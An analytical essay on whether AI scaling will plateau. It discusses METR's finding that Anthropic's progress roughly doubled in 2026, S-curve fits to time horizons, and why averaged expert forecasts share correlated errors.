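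Epoch AI's public index still looks steady over this period, while Anthropic's index shows a sharp acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the top score rose by 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is a rate of about 15 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models overall.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's researchers then got access to data on models that outsiders can't use. They worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5.

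METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate on Anthropic's index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caution that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

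Estimates of the pace of AI progress can change a lot when unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress took a single step up at Mythos, with the same slope before and after. The internal models rule out that reading. Outsiders could also see a plateau where there is none, because a company's released models may stand still while its internal ones improve.

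Few people can check METR's work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

### Does the doubling count for scaling?

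METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI's contribution to research caused about 80% of the acceleration. Training compute kept growing during this time, so the finding about compute is only that its growth didn't speed up.

Suppose Anthropic's score used to rise by 14 points a year, half from larger training runs and half from better methods. If the yearly rise doubles to 28 points and larger runs still add 7, better methods must now add 21. But the rise would also be 28 points if larger runs added nothing and better methods added all of it. We therefore can't tell from the doubling whether larger-scale pretraining still helps.

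Compute may have contributed in another way. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45,

where R&D compute is what researchers use to test ideas. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress speeds up by 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2. A company whose researchers suddenly have twice as many ideas to test has every reason to buy the extra compute. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

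That is scaling in the sense that more chips produced more progress. But it isn't evidence about the scaling laws, because those laws hold the recipe fixed and these experiments are meant to change it.

METR's finding counts against a capability plateau in 2026, at least for tasks with clear goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that all current frontier models use the transformer, so the finding also counts somewhat against an architecture limit close to today's level. As for an input plateau, METR saw no convincing evidence that data, compute or a lack of new algorithms would hold Anthropic back within 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

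### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Two months before Mythos, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged the claim that time horizons grow exponentially. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which means a constant doubling time, about seven months for the period since 2019. It had also tried an S-curve, and dismissed an early plateau because the curve's midpoint lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues took METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

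h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂).

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, and σ is the S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the midpoint date, and γ is the ceiling. The fitted midpoint is June 6, 2025, eight months before publication, so on this fit growth was already slowing.

At the midpoint, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h = γ / 2. The ceiling, γ, is therefore twice the horizon at the midpoint. Bengio and colleagues put the best horizon at about 40 minutes in January 2025, and GPT-5 reached 137 minutes in August. A smooth curve between these points passes through roughly 100 minutes at the midpoint in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

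That is an estimate, because the fitted curve needn't pass through the measured points, but it can't be far off. The fit's mean squared error was 27.37, which must be in square minutes. Over 15 models, the squared errors add up to about 411, so the curve can't miss any model by more than √411 ≈ 20 minutes. The curve was therefore at 157 minutes at most in August, and lower in June. The ceiling must be below twice 157 minutes, which is about 5 hours 15 minutes.

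Later models went far above the likely ceiling. *The Autonomous Frontier*, from Zero Shot Press, gives METR's late November 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, which is above that ceiling, but the confidence interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 then rose to 12 hours. Fox wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this estimate, though noisy, seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth. For Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, about five times the likely ceiling and three times the highest possible one.

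In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, so the later horizons aren't strictly comparable with the ones Ge and colleagues used. The Decoder reports that METR gives a lower bound for Mythos rather than a precise figure because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. But the change of tasks would have had to triple the measured horizons for the fit to hold, and a lower bound is enough to show that a horizon exceeds the predicted ceiling.

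The exponential was also much too low, though closer than the S-curve. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives about 5 hours by April 2026, less than a third of what METR measured.

### Why the fit bent so early

Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised squared errors in minutes. A 20% error on GPT-5 is 27 minutes, while a 20% error on GPT-4, which has a 4-minute horizon, is less than one minute. After squaring, the first error counts more than a thousand times as much as the second. The last few models therefore determined almost the entire shape of the curve, and over a single year a bend is hard to tell from a little noise. METR's line gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, which spreads the influence over all the models.

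Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR didn't choose its curve to minimise that kind of error, and the S-curve has an extra constant to adjust. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that they scored the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

None of this weakens their main point that the data could not exclude either curve. They called continued exponential growth plausible, disclaimed any rigorous forecast of their own, and said they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. METR's S-curve put the midpoint far in the future and theirs put it in the past, though both groups fitted similar data. If the choice of method can move the midpoint by years, the data don't determine where it is. Later models exceeded the ceiling their curve predicted, but that evidence wasn't available when the curves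 were fitted.

### Technologies that level off in turn

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation of how a series of plateaus could look like steady growth. Capability, in their view, is the product of separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. For language models they used two, the base model and reasoning:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. Multiplying them makes sense because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. The fit put the midpoint for base models at November 21, 2024, soon after the release of o1-preview, and the midpoint for reasoning at June 6, 2026. On this account, gains from reasoning hid the slowdown in base models.

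This version forecast almost the same horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026 and a plateau afterwards, so Mythos couldn't be evidence against its timing, but later developments probably are. An S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the product of two can rise by less than a factor of four once both have passed their midpoints. Anthropic's index rose by 16 points between Fable 5, which came out three days after the second midpoint, and the company's unreleased model of November. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the horizon grew more than ninefold. The renewed fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss also casts doubt on the idea that base models levelled off permanently in 2024.

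The broader idea is harder to refute, because one can always add a third technology, such as AI-assisted research. Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about how capability grows when evenly spaced S-curves are multiplied together. With three curves, capability first grows in proportion to e^(3x), where x is time. Growth slows to roughly e^(2x) after the first technology levels off, then to e^x, and stops only after the last one has passed its midpoint.

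The theorem assumes all three technologies are present from the beginning, so the percentage growth rate can only fall. In the real record, growth sped up in 2024. The formula with b and r can reproduce that because it adds reasoning later, as a new technology. So the outlook depends on when the next technology arrives and how much it adds. Ge and colleagues conclude that only knowledge of the field can answer this, and they leave it to others.

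### An early S-curve looks like an exponential

Fits can't settle the matter because an S-curve of this kind starts out as an exponential. The percentage by which it falls below that exponential always equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling and 50% below at half the ceiling.

If time horizons had a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the S-curve would be only 1.2% below the exponential at 12 hours. With a doubling time of four months, Anthropic's figure for the recent trend, the horizon would take about 13 months to reach 100 hours, where the gap would still be only 10%. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could detect such a gap from a few models. The curve would reach its midpoint after about two years. Results from well before the bend barely help to locate it, as with sharp breaks in scaling laws.

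Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, but considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, without a bend so far. The lack of a bend is good evidence against a ceiling close to today's level, but almost no evidence against one fifty or a hundred times higher, since the curve so far would look the same with or without such a ceiling.

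Sceptics who announced a wall in 2024 mistook a pause in one input for a limit on the whole system. Believers can also be mistaken if they treat the recovery as proof that no ceiling exists, because it depended on a new method that happened to arrive at the right time. Without reasoning models, the best score would have risen by 6 points a year and reached about 145 in June 2026, instead of 162. The sceptics would then have looked far more perceptive, even though any ultimate limit of the transformer would have been the same.

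## Why the uncertainty belongs to the whole field

Well-informed people have disagreed about whether scaling will plateau, so asking them doesn't settle the question. In November 2024, about 350 founders and investors at a summit in San Francisco heard two conflicting views on the same day. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said large-scale pretraining seemed to have "genuinely hit a wall", though progress in AI had not, while Amodei said he saw no barrier. Both men knew far more than their listeners, who had no way to tell which of them to believe. The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 has since counted against Wang's view, but that evidence didn't exist in 2024.

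### Individual, private and collective uncertainty

Whether it helps to ask an expert depends on why the answer is missing.

Uncertainty is individual when one person lacks a fact that others have and would share, such as how much text Meta used to train Llama 3, which anyone can look up. It is private when a group keeps the fact to itself, as OpenAI did with its loss values, and collective when nobody has the fact.

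One can test for collective uncertainty by imagining that everyone in the field pools all their data, code and unpublished results. They have plenty of time to study the material but can't run new experiments. If the question would still be open, the uncertainty is collective.

The evidence needed to answer a scaling question can be split between laboratories. One may know how fast the loss of a hybrid design falls in very large runs, and another may know the same about a plain transformer. Neither knows which design scales better, but they could work it out by comparing results.

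| Question | Who knows the answer? | Would pooling settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many tokens did Meta use to train Llama 3? | Anyone who looks it up | Yes |
| What loss did GPT-4.5 reach on OpenAI's code? | Only OpenAI until November 22, 2026, now everyone | Yes |
| Did the disappointing runs of 2024 reach their predicted losses? | Presumably the companies that ran them | Yes |
| Does a rival design scale better than the transformer in the largest runs? | Perhaps some laboratories, in pieces | Perhaps |
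| How low can the loss on OpenAI's code go? | Nobody | No, but it might narrow the range |
| Which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70? | Nobody, as far as is known | Probably not |
| Would a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP follow today's curves? | Nobody | No |

OpenAI has published its models' losses, but it doesn't know the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. Pooling results across labs would help only a little, since even the best model would give only a tighter upper bound on that floor.

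The next abilities are a less clear-cut case. Pachocki wrote for OpenAI that he doesn't know what they will be, and that the earlier ones weren't predictable from the loss either. But another company may already have a model that would reach a loss of 0.69 on OpenAI's code. That company would know what its model can do, but OpenAI would have the test, so nobody would know that those abilities go with that loss. There is no public sign of such a model, and OpenAI's best published loss is 0.732.

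Nobody has done the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so its result is unknown. Pooling could improve the forecast, perhaps a lot, but the largest known run is 400 times smaller.

### What the surveys asked

The most frequently cited figure comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) conducted of its community for a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America.

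That question is about whether scaling is enough for AGI, not whether it will plateau. The Decoder's headline narrows the question's "current AI approaches" to language models.

The 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, where AAAI warns of self-selection bias. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, that would be about 150 to 260 people. That is still enough to show that doubt was common in this group, but few of its members could have seen a leading laboratory's internal results.

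The Forecasting Research Institute uses a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts. They take the task seriously. In the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026, which defined AGI much more precisely than most. The system must be commercially available and must

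- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, and
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panel estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though multiplying medians is only approximate. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

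These answers depend on much more than scaling, and we can't tell from the year alone why someone chose it. They might name a late year because they expect the loss to level off, because they expect AI to stay expensive, or because they doubt that the panel would ever agree.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) comes closest to addressing whether scaling will plateau, but it is a panel's assessment of the field, made every five years, rather than a survey. This year's panel had 12 members. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports the panel's first conclusion, that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel considers computing for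 frontier models too expensive and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to drive the next phase.

This claim is about a plateau in inputs. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from the same institute, gives a verdict that sounds like the opposite. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* quotes that verdict as "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating". The two claims, made within a year of each other, are compatible because capability can accelerate while data and chips run short.

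An agreed text also doesn't show how far its authors disagree. Twelve people who are each 55% confident in a claim can sign the same sentence as twelve who are each 95% confident.

### How well older answers have aged

The AI100 panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The report came out on November 10, and OpenAI published its steeply falling losses twelve days later. Those losses were probably the most relevant numbers in existence, and the panel's published sources couldn't have included them. They don't refute the panel, though, since OpenAI may have achieved them despite shortages of data and chips.

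We can't yet tell whether the 76% in AAAI's survey were right, and the meaning of "current approaches" was changing during the survey, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as reasoning models became part of them. Another answer from the survey is easier to check. About 62% of respondents thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic rather than learned networks. OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 make half look much too high, although how to count the proof checkers and programs that models use as tools is debatable.

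The Forecasting Research panel predicted the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast, with more than seven months of the forecast period remaining.

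Longer forecasts have mostly moved in one direction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, collect several examples:

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers on machines that outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
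| AI researchers on full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| The forecasting site Metaculus on AGI, with a fairly low bar | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |

In the 2023 survey, the median answers to two similar-sounding questions were 69 years apart, so the wording affected the answers more than almost anything a respondent could have known about scaling.

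The steady shift toward earlier years is another reason to doubt the forecasts. A forecaster who expects to name an earlier year next time should name it now, so good forecasts should move later about as often as they move earlier. A long run of surprisingly good results could produce this pattern, but the simpler explanation is that forecasters adjusted too slowly.

A reasonable correction would be to expect somewhat faster progress than the median expert does. But these errors were about the speed of progress, and they are poor evidence about where it ends, because a technology can improve quickly and still have a limit.

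### Why 475 experts can count for fewer than two

Averaging experts' answers should cancel most of their errors if each expert is wrong in a different way, but it doesn't cancel errors they share.

Suppose that the error of each of n experts has variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors are zero on average), and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. To get the variance of the average, we add up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by n²:

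[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first doesn't. The table shows how much of a single expert's variance remains.

| Number of experts | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 68% |
| 20 | 5% | 62% |
| 475 | 0.2% | 60% |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging the answers of 475 surveyed experts reduces the variance by only about 40% compared with asking one expert, and averaging five answers already reduces it by 32%. The average of all 475 has the same variance as the average of about 1.7 independent experts.

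Suppose each expert's forecast of a date is typically off by 10 years. If the errors were independent, the average of 475 forecasts would be off by about half a year. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would be off by almost 8 years. A statistician couldn't detect this from the answers alone, because errors that everyone shares don't make the answers differ. The answers would have a standard deviation of about 6.3 years, and a statistician who assumed independence would report a standard error of 0.3 years, about 27 times too small.

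Nobody has measured the correlation for questions about scaling, because that would require many forecasts with known outcomes. The 0.6 is only an illustration, but there is good reason to think the true value is high. Almost everyone outside the laboratories relies on the same few scaling papers, benchmarks, and charts from METR and Epoch AI. When Hoffmann and colleagues published constants from a search that had stopped too early, everyone who forecast with those constants made the same error until Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it two years later. In the Forecasting Research survey, experts, superforecasters and the public gave nearly identical answers about METR's time horizon, and all three groups' answers were probably too low.

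The panels share people as well as evidence. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired AI100's panel, also sat on AAAI's, and Peter Norvig served on AI100's panel and contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI. The two reports are therefore not independent of each other. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that forecasters and laboratories can make correlated errors because they share social networks and incentives.

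Asking people with different evidence helps much more. If ten experts come from each of two fields, with a correlation of 0.6 within each field and none between the fields, the average of all 20 has 32% of a single expert's variance, about half as much as the average of 475 people from one field. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. This arithmetic supports their recommendation, as long as the newcomers don't all rely on the same METR chart.

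Averaging answers is also different from pooling evidence. Suppose two people start at even odds on whether a plateau is near, and each then finds a clue that is four times as likely if a plateau is near than if it isn't. Each now puts the probability at 80%, so their average is also 80%. If the two clues are independent, the combined odds should be 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both people got the same clue from the same blog post, 80% is right. A survey that records only percentages doesn't show which case applies, so readers can't tell how to combine the answers.

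### What insiders know

People inside the laboratories certainly know important things that outsiders don't. One objection is that they already know whether scaling will plateau, so only outsiders are uncertain. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, but the public learned this only in November. ETV Bharat reports that METR compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Several unreleased models were behind that acceleration. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

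An outsider's picture of the frontier can be most of a year out of date. Insiders had been saying publicly that progress was speeding up, and thezvi complains that people discounted their claims until METR confirmed them. The complaint is fair, and an insider's remark about the next model deserves more weight than an outsider's extrapolation.

But researchers can know the next few points on a curve without knowing where it ends. Infobae reports that METR, even with access to Anthropic's internal data, had no confidence in its finding that nothing would hold progress back over the next twelve months. Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret the evidence. If people with this data can't confidently predict the next twelve months, they can hardly know the transformer's ultimate limit.

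Outsiders can't rule out that a laboratory is hiding a decisive result, such as a huge run with a much higher loss than predicted. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may spend heavily on computing mainly for fear of falling behind a rival, so the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent don't show that companies believe scaling will continue. A secret failure also wouldn't settle much unless the laboratory knew whether the architecture, the data or a badly chosen setting had caused it.

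### Experts with better records

A second objection is that we should listen to the experts who have been right before. This works well for short, precise questions, and Metaculus, for example, has a good record on those that have already resolved. But nobody has a record on the limits of scaling, because no forecast of the final limit has come due. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about when AI would arrive, in which the experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier failed forecasts.

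Luck also produces good records. If 1,000 commentators answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, and those are the ones we are likely to hear from.

Even the best-informed forecasters have misjudged the recent pace of AI progress. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimated the overall acceleration at Anthropic at a factor of about 2, mostly due to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known forecasters of AI timelines, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch. These revisions were sensible responses to new evidence, but they also show that the forecasters didn't already know the answer.

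A good record is a reason to move one's probability towards that person's. It can't turn a collective uncertainty into an individual one.

### Confident people who disagree

The third objection is that either Amodei or LeCun may be right about language models. They contradict each other, but each gives reasons and sounds sure, so calling this shared ignorance might be unfair to the one who is right.

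Either side can be right without knowing that it is, just as someone who bets on red and wins didn't know where the ball would land. To know whether scaling will plateau, either side would need evidence that should persuade a careful, impartial judge who had also seen everything the other side has. Neither has published such evidence. The believers' curves are as consistent with a distant ceiling as with no ceiling, and the sceptics' arguments are mostly about whether scaling is enough for human-level AI.

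The test therefore doesn't require everyone to agree after pooling. Some people never give up a theory, and a question can be settled even if they still disagree. Agreement also doesn't prove knowledge, since a whole field can share a mistake.

Some of the disagreement would probably remain even if everyone shared the same facts. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They don't give numbers for this claim, but they cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts argued for months about the risks of AI and still disagreed substantially. They suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. Without them, one person can see GPT-4.5 as a successful prediction and another can see it as a failed product, and more data won't help until they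 agree on what it would have to show.

### Secrecy and commercial interest

Outsiders often can't tell whether a question is open for everyone or only for them, and this is getting harder as developers disclose less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures disclosure, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Scores were low for data sources and computing resources, two of the inputs that a scaling law needs. Developers also rarely release their training code, so other researchers can't repeat the runs.

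The laboratories have understandable reasons for withholding details. Anthropic defended its redactions on safety grounds, saying the details might help others go faster, but the redactions also protect its lead, and McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive too. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would help competitors, but he published them anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

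Selective publication is harder to correct for than complete silence. Suppose a laboratory publishes four out of five good results and one out of five bad ones, and that good and bad results are equally common. Then 80% of the published results are good, which makes progress look much steadier than it is, while only 20% of the unpublished ones are, so an unpublished result is probably bad. We can't make that inference about a laboratory that never publishes anything. Most laboratories now publish very little, so we can infer almost nothing about how a run went from their silence about it.

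Both sides have a financial reason to exaggerate. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares, and a company that plans to spend hundreds of billions on computing needs investors to believe in scaling. Founders of companies that use other methods, such as Sutskever, LeCun and Hooker, need investors to believe that something else is required. A confident statement from either side is therefore weaker evidence than the same statement from someone with no financial stake. These interests don't make anyone wrong, though, and people often start or join a company because of what they already believed.

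Commercial interests can also affect the evidence that everyone relies on. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when the company announced o3's score, as Sarma and colleagues recount. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But if a widely used score is too high for such a reason, every forecast based on it is wrong in the same direction, and averaging the forecasts can't remove the error.

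Outside reviewers with access can make some private knowledge useful to the public. METR used unpublished material to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Readers of the original report would have reached the right conclusion for poor reasons, without being able to tell. More reviews like this would shrink the private part of the uncertainty about scaling. They would not shrink the part shared by the whole field, but they would make its size much easier to see.

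### What one person can reasonably say

Some answers are still better than others. Nobody knows tomorrow's weather for certain either, but a forecast of a 90% chance of rain is useful. Someone who has studied the evidence on scaling can give a probability and the reasons for it, and another person with the same evidence can reasonably arrive at a somewhat different number.

The rule used to score language models can also be used to score forecasters. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected penalty of 0.61. One who says 99% has an expected penalty of 1.39, more than twice as much, while one who says 50% has an expected penalty of 0.69. An overconfident expert who correctly identifies the likelier outcome can therefore score worse than someone who admits complete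 ignorance.

A probability should be attached to a question that someone could check. "Will scaling plateau?" can be checked only if it specifies a quantity and a date. It also helps to separate what the speaker believes from what the field has established, because listeners tend to take "I don't know" as a gap in one person's knowledge and look for a better expert.

In December 2026, a careful answer might be, "I think there's about an 85% chance that some laboratory will report a lower pretraining loss on the same test by the end of 2027, because the newest unreleased models were still improving. Most of the other 15% is the chance that laboratories slow down on purpose or stop publishing. I don't know where the improvement will stop, and nobody has shown that the people who build the models know either."
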